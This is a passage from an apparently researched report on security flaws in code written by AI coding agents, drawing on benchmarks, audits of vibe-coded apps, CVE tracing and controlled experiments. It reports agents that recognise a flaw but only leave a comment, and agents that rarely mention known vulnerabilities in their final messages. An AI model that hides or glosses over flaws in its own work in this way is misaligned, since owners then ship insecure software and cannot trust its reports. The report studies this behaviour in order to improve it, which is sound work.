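The first two reasons are plausible and could explain why models keep omitting a defence they can write. The third fits large applications better than it fits these tests. In *CWEval*'s log-injection tasks, the same short function receives the input and writes the log, so there is almost nothing to follow. The third reason is also hard to reconcile with GPT-5's success on response splitting.

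OpenAI's main models can fairly be said to have stalled on single functions. In both series, they improved sharply with GPT-5 in 2025 and then stayed at about the same level for a year, though they still had room to improve. Anthropic's Opus models made most of their gains in Veracode's test after that, so the field as a whole has not stalled.

Benchmarks for agents have a shorter history but point to faster recent progress. In Endor Labs' version of SusVibes, the joint pass rate nearly doubled between Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, although timeouts may have lowered the older model's score. As with Google's models on *CWEval*, the gap between the functional and joint pass rates obscures this progress. It widened from 41 to 50 points because Fable 5.1 solved many more tasks, even though a smaller share of its working code was insecure.

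But even if models improve on average, the remaining flaws may not disappear. The regular-expression search shows that a more capable model can introduce a risk by writing more flexible code. Log injection has persisted through several generations of models even though it is simple to prevent. Companies may need to train models specifically to avoid such flaws.

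## What audits and vulnerability records show about software in use

Benchmarks mostly test agents on code where somebody once made a security mistake. Published software gives a broader picture, because it includes plenty of harmless code and its owners have had a chance to fix flaws. It is also harder to study, because researchers have to work out which parts an agent wrote and search for flaws without knowing whether any exist.

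### Two hundred applications on the web

In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 applications that anyone could visit online. Vibe-coded applications aren't labeled as such, so the researchers searched GitHub for traces of two tools: Claude Code, which leaves a settings folder in a project, and Lovable, which adds a line naming itself to the web pages it makes. They found 74,800 projects, and 38,078 remained after they removed tutorials, poorly documented projects and very small or very large ones.

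A project counted as vibe-coded if its first commit and at least 90% of all its commits carried an AI tool's signature, and if AI had written at least 90% of its lines. The researchers still found substantial logic written by people in projects below the 90% threshold. A total of 9,041 projects qualified.

These criteria show who wrote the code but not whether anyone read it. A project whose developer reviewed every line from Claude Code would also qualify, although Fowler would not call that vibe coding. Deng and colleagues consider careful review unlikely because the projects grew so fast. The median project had 8,254 lines of code and went from first to last commit in 8.4 days.

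About 96% of the projects were web applications, and 984 of those were running at a public address. The researchers picked 200 at random. Claude Code and GitHub Copilot each audited every application twice, with two different sets of security instructions. Most of what they reported did not survive checking:

| Stage | Reports remaining |
|---|---|
| Reports from all four audits | 11,150 |
| After merging duplicates and keeping only flaws that AI had introduced | 2,125 |
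| After an agent checked whether an attacker could exploit each flaw, using harmless probes of the live site | 1,287 |
| After two of the researchers independently confirmed each flaw | 1,186 |

Even after duplicates were removed, 44% of the suspected flaws turned out not to be exploitable. Studies that count a tool's warnings without checking them may therefore overstate the number of exploitable flaws.

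The audits could also have missed flaws. Two outside security researchers reviewed 20 of the applications without seeing the audit reports and found nothing new. Deng and colleagues therefore estimate a miss rate below 15%, using the rule of thumb that if something happens in none of n cases, its true rate is probably below 3/n. That limit applies to the share of applications in which such reviewers would find something new, not the share of flaws the audits missed. The audits found 95.7% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, a deliberately vulnerable practice application.

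Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one confirmed vulnerability, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. The median vulnerable application had six. The researchers rated 18% of the vulnerabilities critical and 47% high severity. One healthcare provider's platform exposed a large amount of customer information.

Broken access control, which lets people see or do things they should not, affected 64% of the applications. Injection affected 54% and login failures 51.5%. In LSCBench, agents also did poorly on access control. They did somewhat better on injection, but a web application has many places where injection can occur, and one mistake is enough for the application to count as affected.

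Larger applications had more flaws but fewer per line. Those with up to 5,000 lines averaged 2.1 flaws, or 0.85 per 1,000 lines, while those with more than 20,000 averaged 12.4, or 0.22 per 1,000. Larger applications may contain more harmless code, or the auditing agents may have missed more flaws in them.

The audit did not include similar applications written by hand. Deng and colleagues list OWASP's industry figures beside their own, which are much larger. OWASP reports broken access control in 3.74% of applications, for example. But they warn against a direct comparison because OWASP's data differ in scope and in how people looked for flaws. The 91% figure therefore shows that these applications were unsafe to put online, but not that amateurs would have done better by hand.

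### How the flaws got in

For every vulnerability, two researchers read the code, its history and any comments, and agreed on a cause:

| Cause | Share of flaws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke a security rule that the request left out | 55.5% | A page displays outside text without making it safe |
| The design was suitable only for a demonstration | 14.7% | The browser stores login tokens in a form that anyone can decode |
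| The agent added a protection in some places but not others | 9.3% | New routes into the server require a key, but 11 older ones do not |
| A repair weakened security | 8.4% | A second login with a built-in password gets around an error in the first |
| The agent left a security step to the user | 6.1% | The user has to keep backups out of the published project |
| The agent never finished the security code | 4.2% | The login does not check the password |
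| The agent relied on something that does not exist | 1.1% | The code calls an imaginary encryption function |
| The instructions were insecure | 0.8% | The project's guide says to hide a secret key with a simple cipher |

More than half of the flaws broke an unstated policy, as the document importer did. Most of these policies were general practices that a competent developer would follow without being asked, such as storing passwords safely, checking input before using it and enforcing access rules on the server.

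A coding agent can write down a security rule and still break it. In the unfinished login, the agent left a note to add password checking once the database had a password field, but let users in without checking passwords. Nobody acted on the note before the application went online. Flaws of this type were rare, but 90% of them were critical or high severity.

The researchers could rarely see what the user had asked for, because the conversation with an agent is usually not saved with the project. They counted an instruction as insecure only if it survived in a file or comment, so the true share is probably higher than 0.8%. Some flaws they attributed to an unstated rule may have come from an insecure instruction instead.

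To test whether the same mistakes would happen again, Deng and colleagues returned 70 projects to their state just before a flaw appeared and asked for the same feature in short, non-expert language. An agent running GPT-5.6-Terra reproduced the flaw in 54 of 210 attempts (26%). Because the first attempt had gone wrong in every case, a second attempt would tend to look better even with the same model, so the result doesn't show that GPT-5.6-Terra was four times as safe as whatever wrote the original code.

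The researchers also varied the model, the instructions and the harness. Across these variations, the agents reproduced a flaw 434 times, and in 90 of those cases they had explicitly recognised the risk. They often wrote a warning or a comment instead of fixing the flaw.

### Security debt in agents' pull requests

Vibe-coded applications are an extreme case because one person usually builds them in a hurry. *Trust but Verify?* (Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala, 2026) examines code that agents contributed to open-source projects. It covers 16,112 file changes in 4,022 pull requests from AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests. The study looked for security smells, which are patterns that suggest a risk without proving that an attack would work.

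The study covered only files where mistakes can be especially damaging, such as settings for servers and automated builds, files that hold passwords, and scripts that run system commands. Two language models checked the lines added by each pull request, and a smell counted if either model flagged it. To test this method, Sakib and colleagues compared its results with human labels for 376 changes. About 91% of the flags were correct, and the models found about 78% of the smells.

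By this measure, 38.9% of the pull requests had at least one smell. The rate ranged from 34.9% for Codex to 45.5% for Copilot, and it reached 53.6% for pull requests of 1,000 lines or more. But 82.3% of all smells concerned the software supply chain, mostly components that a project downloads without specifying the exact version. To exploit this weakness, an attacker has to compromise the component's supplier and publish a malicious version, which the project then installs automatically.

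Nearly all the critical smells were reports of hard-coded credentials, meaning passwords or keys written directly into the project. Of 272 suspected secrets that the researchers classified, only 74 were genuine. People had introduced 50 of these and agents the other 24, or about one for every 168 pull requests. An agent's pull request can contain commits from the people working with it, so the account that opened it may not be responsible for everything in it. Reviewers and automated tools reported only 14 of the 74 genuine secrets.

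### From a published vulnerability back to an agent

The Vibe Security Radar, a project of Georgia Tech's Systems Software & Security Lab (SSLab), collects CVE records and similar public advisories and looks for the commit that fixed each flaw. It then uses git blame to find which earlier commit last changed the vulnerable lines. If that commit carries a signature, such as a co-author line or a bot's email address, from one of about 40 AI coding tools, the case becomes a candidate.

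The last commit to change a line may only have reformatted it, so a language model analyzes the fix to identify the flaw, then assesses whether the AI-signed commit caused it. According to the project's description, the model may misjudge borderline cases.

One of the listed flaws closely resembles the importer's. OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, put an identifier that came with a media file into a temporary file's name without sanitizing it, so an attacker who controlled the identifier could make the program write outside the temporary folder. Georgia Tech SSLab's *Vibe Security Radar* traces this path traversal flaw, CVE-2026-22171, to Claude Code and rates its severity high. The record contains no evidence that anyone exploited it, and versions from 2026.2.19 on do not have it.

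The monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 15 in February and 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* counts about 18 for 2025, for a total of 74. The March figure apparently covers less than three weeks, because The Register's *Using AI to code does not mean your code is more secure* gives the same total as of 20 March. The latest count on the radar's dashboard, with data up to 24 March, is 78, of which 43 are critical or high.

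Those 78 cases come from 46,831 advisories, but the radar can trace a vulnerability only when it has the fix, which it had for just 24% of them. The AI-linked cases make up 0.7% of those roughly 11,200 advisories. AI's actual share of vulnerabilities may be different, since the radar counts only cases where it detects AI. Hanqing Zhao, the radar's founder, told The Register that the remaining cases were not necessarily human-written.

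The radar probably misses many cases. Claude Code accounts for the most, but it signs its commits, while code accepted from Copilot's inline suggestions carries no mark. The radar therefore cannot rank tools by safety. OpenClaw has more than 300 advisories and appears to rely heavily on vibe coding, but its developers removed most traces of AI, and the radar could confirm only about 20 cases. Zhao told Infosecurity Magazine that the true number across open source was probably five to ten times the detected one, or roughly 400 to 700, an informed guess based on projects like OpenClaw.

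The radar also cannot cover closed-source code or flaws that never receive a public record. Flaws in many of the websites that Deng and colleagues audited fall into the second group, because people rarely file a CVE record for a flaw in one small business's website.

The rapid growth is hard to interpret. OpenClaw alone supplied more than a quarter of the first 74 cases, so some of the rise may reflect how closely people examined one popular program. More generally, the number of cases that the radar finds in a month is roughly

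N = C · v · d · s

where C is the amount of AI-written code in use, v the number of vulnerabilities per unit of code, d the share of those vulnerabilities that somebody finds and publishes that month, and s the share that the radar can trace to an AI tool. Only v describes how secure the code is.

The number of pull requests that began with an agent's draft rose about sixfold between March and September 2026. That growth alone would eventually raise the radar's monthly count from 35 to about 200, even if agents' code became no less secure. The share of flaws that people find may also be growing. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) cites an updated forecast that puts CVE records of all kinds more than 46% above the original forecast for 2026, because of AI-assisted discovery and changes in reporting. The radar proves that flaws in agents' code reach real products, but since either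 change would raise its totals, they cannot show whether agents are getting safer.

### The agent's mistake or the owner's

OpenClaw's flaw was plainly in the code, but responsibility is harder to assign when a flaw lies in a setting. Deng and colleagues cite a severity of 9.3 out of 10 for CVE-2025-48757, which concerns websites generated by Lovable. The sites' databases lacked adequate row-level security, the rules that determine which records each visitor may read, so people who had not logged in could access other users' data.

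By CISA's secure-by-default standard, this is mainly a failure of Lovable's tool, because its customers include people who have never heard of row-level security. The site owners could also be blamed, since the rules are part of the database's configuration.

A similar problem affected Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to Kapernikov's *The Reality Of Vibe Coding Ai Agents And The Security Debt Crisis*, the security company Wiz reported that a misconfigured Moltbook database had exposed 1.5 million access keys and 35,000 email addresses. Kapernikov blames vibe coding. That may be right, but the account is second-hand, and it is unclear from the misconfiguration alone whether an agent chose the setting or a person changed it later.

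The owner's part is clearer in one case from the audit of 200 applications. The application saved backups of its database in the project folder, and the owner published the folder on GitHub, exposing users' names, email addresses and scrambled passwords. The agent's design depended on the owner excluding the backups. An experienced developer would probably have done so, but the agent could have excluded them with one line in a settings file. Deng and colleagues classified only 72 of the 1,186 flaws as depending on a step that the user forgot.

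### The tenfold figure from industry

Most company code is private. One widely repeated claim about it is that developers who use AI make three to four times as many commits and cause ten times as many security findings. The claim comes from Apiiro's *4x Velocity, 10x Vulnerabilities* (2025), a blog post by a company that sells software security tools. SiliconANGLE's *Apiiro report finds AI code assistants increase developer speed* (2025) describes the sample as more than 7,000 developers and 62,000 code repositories at a single Fortune 20 company that used GitHub Copilot, but Apiiro refers to Fortune 50 "enterprises" in the plural.

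The fourfold difference in commits is between developers who used AI and colleagues who did not, while the tenfold rise in security findings is over time. Apiiro counted the new security findings from AI-generated code each month and found about ten times as many in June 2025 as in December 2024. Some of that rise would have occurred simply because developers were producing more code with AI. Dividing ten by four therefore does not give the increase in risk per commit.

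A finding is also just a problem that a security tool has flagged, and nobody necessarily checked whether an attacker could exploit it. Apiiro's later *Securing AI-Assisted Software Development* nevertheless states that developers with AI assistants produced three to four times as much code as their peers and "introduced 10x the number of vulnerabilities". The original figures counted commits and findings, and the tenfold increase was a rise over six months rather than a difference between two groups of developers. The original data may still point to a serious problem at that company, but they do not show that AI makes code ten times less secure.

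### Agents compared with people

Some comparisons with human developers favour the agents. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) used the same AIDev collection as Sakib and colleagues and added human pull requests from projects that also received agents' work. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025. Kraishan automatically searched the Python, JavaScript and TypeScript code they added for patterns associated with eight types of flaw, and found at least one such pattern in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the human ones.

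However, agents and people produced about the same number of suspicious patterns per line. Much of the agents' advantage came from hard-coded credentials, which appeared in 0.9% of their pull requests and 2.2% of human ones. Pattern searches are good at detecting hard-coded passwords but cannot detect missing access checks, so they favour agents if omitted rules are agents' main weakness, as the audit suggests.

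The rate also differed between agents. Claude Code's was 9.5%, about twice the human rate, but its median pull request changed 495 lines, compared with 52 for people, and larger changes have more room for mistakes. Kraishan had only 241 of Claude Code's pull requests to analyse, and users may have given it different work.

A study of a later period found that agents did modestly worse than people on security. In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026 and ran a scanner on the changed files before and after every commit. Per line of code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many security findings as people and 1.51 times as many severe ones. The components agents added also had slightly more known vulnerabilities than those people added.

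Xia and Miller then followed each line to see whether a later commit changed it to fix a security problem. The rate of such fixes was 20% higher for agents' lines, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 18% lower to 75% higher, so the result is compatible with no difference or a large one. Some of the code counted as human may have come from AI tools that left no signature, which would make the two groups look more alike than they are.

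Human involvement seems to matter more than whether an agent took part at all. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied real users' sessions with coding agents, found that vibe-coded commits introduced flaws detected by a scanner at about 3.8 times the rate of human-only commits and 3.2 times the rate of commits people and agents wrote together. The rate for joint commits was therefore only about 1.2 times the human-only rate, close to Xia and Miller's 1.14. Some of the gap could come from the tasks, because those that users hand over completely, such as building a new website, may differ from those they share with an agent.

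Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Code in the Wild*, found that in the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, AI mostly wrote tests, documentation and routine connecting code, while people still wrote most of the core logic and security-critical settings. An average over all code could therefore make AI-written code look safer than it would be if AI did the same work as people. Among more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE records, some types of flaw were unusually common in AI-written code, and nearly identical insecure passages appeared in unrelated projects.

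Wang and colleagues identified AI-written code by its style, so they could include code without a signature. However, the human examples in their test set dated from 2008 to 2010, and the AI examples came from recent models. A detector could do well on that test by telling old code from new, so its accuracy on code people write today is uncertain.

*A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that the security differences between likely AI code and matched human code depended on the programming language. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) found identifiable flaws in 16–19% of the Python files it attributed to AI tools, compared with 3–7% of the TypeScript files. A study with a lot of Python could therefore report a much higher flaw rate for AI code than one with a lot of TypeScript, even if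 the tools were equally good.

### Why the rates differ so much

These studies and the benchmarks produce rates from 3% to 91%, largely because they count different things:

| Source | What it counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | Vibe-coded applications with at least one confirmed vulnerability | 91% |
| Wu and colleagues | Working benchmark solutions that failed hidden attacks | 72–82%, depending on the model |
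| Sakib and colleagues | Pull requests with a security smell in high-risk files | 38.9% |
| Schreiber and Tippe | AI-attributed code with an identifiable flaw | 12.1% |
| Kraishan | Agents' pull requests with a pattern linked to one of eight flaw types | 2.9% |

Flaw rates depend heavily on whether they are measured per file or per application. If each file independently had a 12.1% chance of containing a flaw, an application with 20 such files would have at least one flaw with probability 1 − (1 − 0.121)^20, or about 92%. Real files are not independent, and many contain nothing risky, but the example shows that a low rate for files and a high rate for whole applications can both be right.

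How researchers define a problem affects the rate they report just as much. Sakib and colleagues and Kraishan drew on the same collection of pull requests, but one rate is 13 times the other. Sakib and colleagues selected high-risk files and counted components without a fixed version, which made up most of the problems they found. Kraishan examined ordinary source code and did not look for such components.

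Unlike benchmarks, audits also cover harmless code, which lowers the number of flaws per line, but they can find several unrelated flaws in one application. Benchmarks usually test the code an agent produces without help, whereas published code may have been reviewed and later repaired. The owners of the 200 audited applications could have made such repairs too, but 182 of the applications still had at least one flaw.

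The rate for whole applications matters most to a shop owner who wants to put a booking page online. A company deciding whether agents should take over work from its developers needs to compare the two on the same tasks, with the same review, and the studies of public code can only approximate that comparison.

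## Experiments that change the request, the surrounding code or the library

The security of an agent's code depends on the model, but also on whether the request mentions security, whether the project already contains good or bad examples, and whether a library makes the safe choice automatically or leaves it to the programmer. These factors all vary at once in published software, so auditors cannot separate their effects. Several research groups have therefore given agents the same task more than once, changing a single condition each time.

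### One added sentence

The simplest change is to ask for secure code. Wu and colleagues reran four of their six models on all 450 LSCBench tasks. They added one sentence to each request, instructing the agent to meet the functional requirements while keeping the code "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities". They didn't name any type of flaw or explain how to prevent one.

| Model | Code works, with reminder | Joint pass rate, without → with reminder | Working code that fails the security tests, without → with reminder |
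|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 87.6% | 24.7% → 46.2% | 72% → 47% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.6% | 21.3% → 38.2% | 75% → 56% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 91.8% | 22.0% → 37.6% | 75% → 59% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 70.4% | 18.0% → 19.1% | 75% → 73% |

GPT-5.6-Sol wrote secure code for 208 tasks instead of 111. For the three models that improved, the share of working code changed by at most 2.5 percentage points, so they did not become safer by writing programs that do less.

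Wu and colleagues take the remaining failures as a sign that models lack knowledge of secure coding. The improvement suggests a different problem, because the added sentence contains no such knowledge. On the tasks that GPT-5.6-Sol newly secured, it must already have been able to recall or work out a suitable defence, but it did not use one until security was mentioned.

The reminder helped most where the defence is a standard technique. The three models reached joint pass rates of about 50% on deserialization, path handling and memory safety. They stayed near the bottom on information exposure and server-side request forgery, where the defence depends on a policy that the reminder did not supply.

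DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 1.1 points, or five tasks, which could easily be chance. Wu and colleagues found that this model often omits basic defences and skips testing, and a general request may not change either.

Even with the reminder, about half of GPT-5.6-Sol's working code was still vulnerable. But that one sentence nearly doubles the joint pass rate and takes almost no effort to add. Companies that make agents could include it in the harness's standing instructions so that users would not have to think of it, which would fit the secure-by-default principle. LSCBench contains no harmless tasks, so it cannot measure the sentence's effect on them. An agent might, for example, add pointless checks to a script that renames photos.

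### When the agent has already been reminded

Zhao and colleagues were more pessimistic about prompting in their work on SusVibes. The two studies are easier to reconcile given that agents on SusVibes had a general security reminder from the start, so their low scores already reflect the kind of help that Wu and colleagues added. Zhao and colleagues did not report a run without the reminder, so nobody can tell from their data how much it helped.

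The researchers tested whether more specific guidance would help further. In one version, the agent received a list describing the types of flaw in the benchmark and picked the relevant ones before writing code. In the other, they told the agent which type the task was testing.

| Instructions | Code works | Joint pass rate | Working code that fails the security tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 79% |
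| The agent first picks likely types of flaw | 50.0% | 14.5% | 71% |
| The researchers name the type of flaw | 55.4% | 15.1% | 73% |

The gains in the joint pass rate amount to five and six tasks out of 186. Working code became somewhat safer in both versions, but less of the code worked, especially when the agent picked the flaws itself. Some solutions that had been both working and secure stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent concentrated on security and neglected ordinary requirements.

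The agent was also poor at predicting which types of security flaw each task could lead to. It picked an average of 7.2 types per task, although the tasks had an average of only 1.1. Its picks still included only 56% of the correct types when its code worked but was insecure, and 67% when its code worked and was secure. Identifying the right flaw may have helped the agent write the defence, but some tasks may make both the flaw and the defence more obvious.

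Surprisingly, naming the correct type of flaw helped little more than letting the agent guess it. A type is much less specific than a rule, though. "Path traversal" would probably be enough of a hint for the document importer, because the defence is the same almost everywhere, but an agent could not work out from "information exposure" which of a program's many settings has to stay out of a report.

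The two experiments also used different models. Zhao and colleagues tried these instructions only with Claude 4 Sonnet, released in May 2025. The models in the LSCBench experiment, most of them more than a year newer, may make better use of a hint, though DeepSeek-V4-Pro's result shows that a recent model doesn't always do so. Running the newer models on SusVibes with and without its reminder would show how much of the contrast comes from the models and how much from the tasks.

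### Written rules for agents

People forget to type reminders, so many projects keep lasting instructions in a file that the agent reads at the start of each session. Few of these files contain much about security. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 instruction files in which 14.8% had any security-related content. In another study of 12,110 rules files for the code editor Cursor, about 4.4% of the instructions concerned security.

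*PRECEPT* (2026), a study of whether agents learn from their security failures, uses six levels of such guidance, from very general to very specific. The most general is a one-line reminder, followed by all 218 principles in OWASP's list of secure coding practices. The most specific are instructions written for a single task and a description of the correct repair. Anyone can supply the general levels, but only someone who has already found the flaw can describe the correct repair.

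CodeGuard, a set of security rules for coding agents, falls between these extremes. Cisco released it as open source in October 2025 and later donated it to the Coalition for Secure AI. Maple and Groetzinger (2026) describe 23 categories of rules in *Double your coding agent's chances of writing secure code*. Some rules, such as a ban on writing passwords into code, apply to all code, and others only to certain languages or tasks. They report that CodeGuard produced a 79% improvement over Claude Code alone.

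That percentage is a relative gain. Tessl's *AI Code Security* reports that secure-code success rose from 47% to 84%, or 37 percentage points. Maple works for Tessl, which distributes CodeGuard to developers, and Groetzinger is an engineer at Cisco. Tessl warns that the result is self-reported and indicates only the direction of the effect. According to Tessl's *cisco/software-security*, the 84% is an average over five test scenarios, so one scenario could move it by up to 20 points.

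Cisco has also run a much larger test, which an employee posting as thomas-bartlett describes in *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?*. Two simple agents, both using GPT-5, answered the same 2,717 programming requests. One could look up 22 CodeGuard rules and had instructions to check for relevant guidelines before writing code. Static scanners reported 415 problems in code from the agent without the rules and 264 in code from the agent with them, or 36% fewer.

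Cisco had written 680 of the requests to match its own rules, but the number of reported problems also fell on two outside benchmarks, by 59% and 29%. Most of the code had no reported problems to begin with. On the largest benchmark, with 1,916 requests, the share of answers with no reported problems rose from 91.2% to 93.1%.

The experiment did not compare CodeGuard with a one-sentence reminder, so some of the effect may come from mentioning good practice at all rather than from the rules themselves. It also did not check whether the code worked. In Cisco's example, an agent is asked for code that turns text sent by a user back into data. Without the rules, the agent used a Python format that can run an attacker's code. With CodeGuard, it used JSON, which is much safer. JSON is a good choice for a new program, but if existing customers send their data in the old format, the safer version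 will not be able to read it.

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) did measure function as well as security, though with written security requirements of its own and not with CodeGuard. It used the applications from BaxBench, which the model first wrote directly and an agent then wrote in two Python web frameworks, FastAPI and Flask. The paper gives the joint successes and the percentages in the last column, and the number of working applications follows from them:

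| How the code was written | Request | Applications that work | Work and resist the attacks | Share of working applications that resist the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | No reminder | 26 | 17 | 65% |
| Model alone | With requirements | 21 | 18 | 86% |
| Agent, FastAPI | No reminder | 23 | 16 | 70% |
| Agent, FastAPI | With requirements | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Agent, Flask | No reminder | 24 | 18 | 75% |
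| Agent, Flask | With requirements | 19 | 16 | 84% |

In all three settings, the requirements made working applications safer but left about five fewer applications working, so the joint pass rate hardly changed. The samples are small, and none of the differences in the joint rate is statistically significant. More of the applications rejected the inputs that the attacks rely on. Strict input checks may explain both the improved safety and the drop in working applications, since a program that rejects suspicious requests can also reject legitimate ones.

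The joint pass rate counts a broken application and a vulnerable one as equally bad. But as with fail-safe defaults, an owner is more likely to notice and repair a page that wrongly rejects bookings than one that leaks addresses. Requirements that turn some hidden failures into visible ones could therefore be worthwhile even if they do not raise the joint pass rate on the first attempt. The owner would still have to make sure the repair does not remove the protection.

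### Insecure neighbours

An agent also takes guidance from a project's existing code. When it builds the document importer, it first reads how the application already handles uploads, and if that code lacks a check, the agent may leave it out too. Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich tested this by giving agents identical tasks in projects that differed only in how secure the similar code was.

In their first experiment, the agent built the server side of a web application next to several finished ones. It had 24 applications to build, each in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust, for a total of 96 tasks. The finished neighbours had no role in the new application and the request did not mention them, but they shared at least one type of possible flaw with it. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of every neighbour, checked that both worked, and also ran each task with no neighbours.

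Neighbouring code had a modest effect on the joint pass rate, even though the agent had no need to read it. Insecure neighbours lowered the rate by an average of 3.4 percentage points compared with no neighbours, with drops ranging from 2.1 points for Claude Opus 5 to 4.5 for GLM 5.3. Secure neighbours raised it by an average of 4.4 points, with gains ranging from 1.4 points for GLM 5.3 to 9.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

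The second experiment used real C and C++ projects, where new code has to fit in with the old. Sun and colleagues started from known memory flaws in five widely used projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the document software Ghostscript. They removed the code around each flaw and described what the missing code should do without mentioning the danger. They then found similar code elsewhere in the project and prepared two versions of the project, one where that code was secure and one where it was insecure. Each agent attempted the 20 pairs of tasks five times. An attempt succeeded if the project compiled and an input known to trigger the original flaw no longer did so.

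The old code had a much larger effect here. All five models did worse in the insecure version, by 25 to 49 percentage points (35.4 on average). GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was not.

One task came from OpenSC, which lets programs use smart cards. The agent had to write code that builds the path to a file on a card, and a neighbouring source file did the same for another kind of card. When the neighbouring code checked that the path would fit in the memory set aside for it, GPT-5.6 Sol included such a check. When the neighbouring code had no check, GPT-5.6 Sol left it out too, and the test input crashed the program.

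The larger figure does not necessarily apply to all programming, because the researchers kept only tasks with similar code elsewhere in the project, and fewer than a third of the 804 candidate flaws they searched had any. The comparison also has no neutral condition, because these tasks make no sense outside their projects, so the researchers cannot tell how much of the 35.4 points comes from bad examples doing harm and how much from good ones helping. A project that compiles may also not meet the requirements in its description.

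The agents seem to copy particular patterns instead of becoming careless in general. When the flaws in the surrounding code were of types that could not occur in the new application, the results changed little and in no consistent direction. Wu and colleagues had suggested that agents filling gaps in existing code tend to reproduce its vulnerable design. Sun and colleagues' experiments varying the surrounding code make that explanation more convincing.

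### "Follow the style" and "be careful"

Developers often ask an agent to match a project's conventions, which is normally sensible. In the experiments, an instruction to "follow the same structure and code style" strengthened the influence of both secure and insecure existing code. For GLM 5.3, the harm from insecure neighbours doubled from 4.5 to 9.0 points. In the C and C++ projects, the gap between the secure and insecure versions widened for all five models, to between 39 and 55 points. With this instruction, five neighbours also had a stronger effect than one.

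The opposite instruction told the agent to be careful with existing code and not to "bring in bugs from it". It narrowed the gap for every model in the C and C++ projects. In the web applications, it removed the harm for Claude Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3 and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. But agents also learned less from secure neighbouring code than when told to follow the existing style. They apparently relied less on all old code, whether secure or not, and did not get better at telling the two apart.

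Sun and colleagues also tried a general reminder to follow good security practice and avoid common vulnerabilities. It substantially improved web applications built without neighbours, which agrees with the LSCBench result. In the C and C++ projects, the reminder helped GLM 5.3 and both Claude models more than the warning about old code did, but the warning helped the two OpenAI models more. A gap of 11 to 32 points remained with either instruction.

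The researchers warn of a cycle in which each copied flaw becomes an example for later code. They studied only one step of it, but their figures allow a rough estimate of where it might lead. Let q be the share of similar places in a project that are already insecure. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 9% of attempts when the old code was secure and in 58% when it was insecure. If the failure rate rises in a straight line between those values, then

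failure rate of new code = 0.09 + 0.49q

New code is as insecure as the old code when q = 0.09 / (1 − 0.49), or about 18%. A clean project would slowly get worse until it reached that level, which is about twice the model's failure rate with clean examples. In a project that started above that level, the percentage of insecure code would fall, but the total number of flaws would keep growing.

With the general security reminder, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in all 100 attempts in the secure version and in 68% in the insecure one. The formula then becomes 0.32q, whose only stable level is zero, so a clean project would stay clean. Real projects will not follow a linear formula, and 20 tasks are too few to rule out occasional failures. Still, the calculation supports Sun and colleagues' advice to repair existing flaws before giving an agent new work and to include a security reminder. The two measures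 seem to work better together than alone.

### Flaws that agents recognise when asked

An agent might copy a flaw because it does not recognize it as one. To test this, Sun and colleagues continued the conversations in which GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had written vulnerable C or C++ code. In one continuation, they asked the agent to review its work for bugs. In a separate one, they asked why it had written the code that way.

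| Model | Identified the flaw when asked to review | Said it had followed similar, vulnerable code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Average | 69.9% | 76.5% |

To count as identifying a flaw, the model had to describe it specifically, and a vague warning about memory was not enough. So in most cases the model could recognise a mistake that it had itself made. This fits the LSCBench reminder experiment, in which models also showed more security knowledge than their first attempts suggested.

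The agents rarely raised the problem on their own. Claude Opus 5.5 warned about the flaw in its final message in 11.8% of the vulnerable cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%. GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never did. An owner who reads only that message would almost never learn of the flaw, though asking the agent one more question would often reveal it.

Asking an agent about bugs also encourages it to find some. Sun and colleagues asked only about code they knew was vulnerable, so their experiment does not show how often the same agents would report bugs in sound code. A model's account of its own reasons may also be a plausible story produced afterwards. Here, the controlled comparison supports the agents' explanation, because changing the old code changed what they wrote.

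Familiarity with the project didn't reliably prevent insecure code either. GLM 5.3 mentioned remembering the original code in 64% of its recorded reasoning. In half of its attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the original source but couldn't because it had no internet access. Both models still wrote less secure code when the surrounding examples were insecure.

### Libraries that choose for the programmer

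Kimi-K3's configuration importer was vulnerable because the agent accepted a parser's default setting. With a safe default, the same line of code would have been safe. Santos de Moura and colleagues collected 380,800 short programs that show how much such defaults matter, since the benchmark tests many of the same flaws in several languages.

The clearest example is signed tokens. After a visitor logs in, many websites issue a token, a short text that identifies the visitor and carries a signature to prevent forgery. The token also names the algorithm used to sign it. A secure program accepts only the algorithm specified in its own code, but the insecure programs in this test accepted any algorithm from a whole family. This flaw appeared in 73% of the working answers in Go and 71% in C, but only 4% in Python. The Python library requires the programmer to name the algorithm before it reads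 a token, so nearly every Python answer named one.

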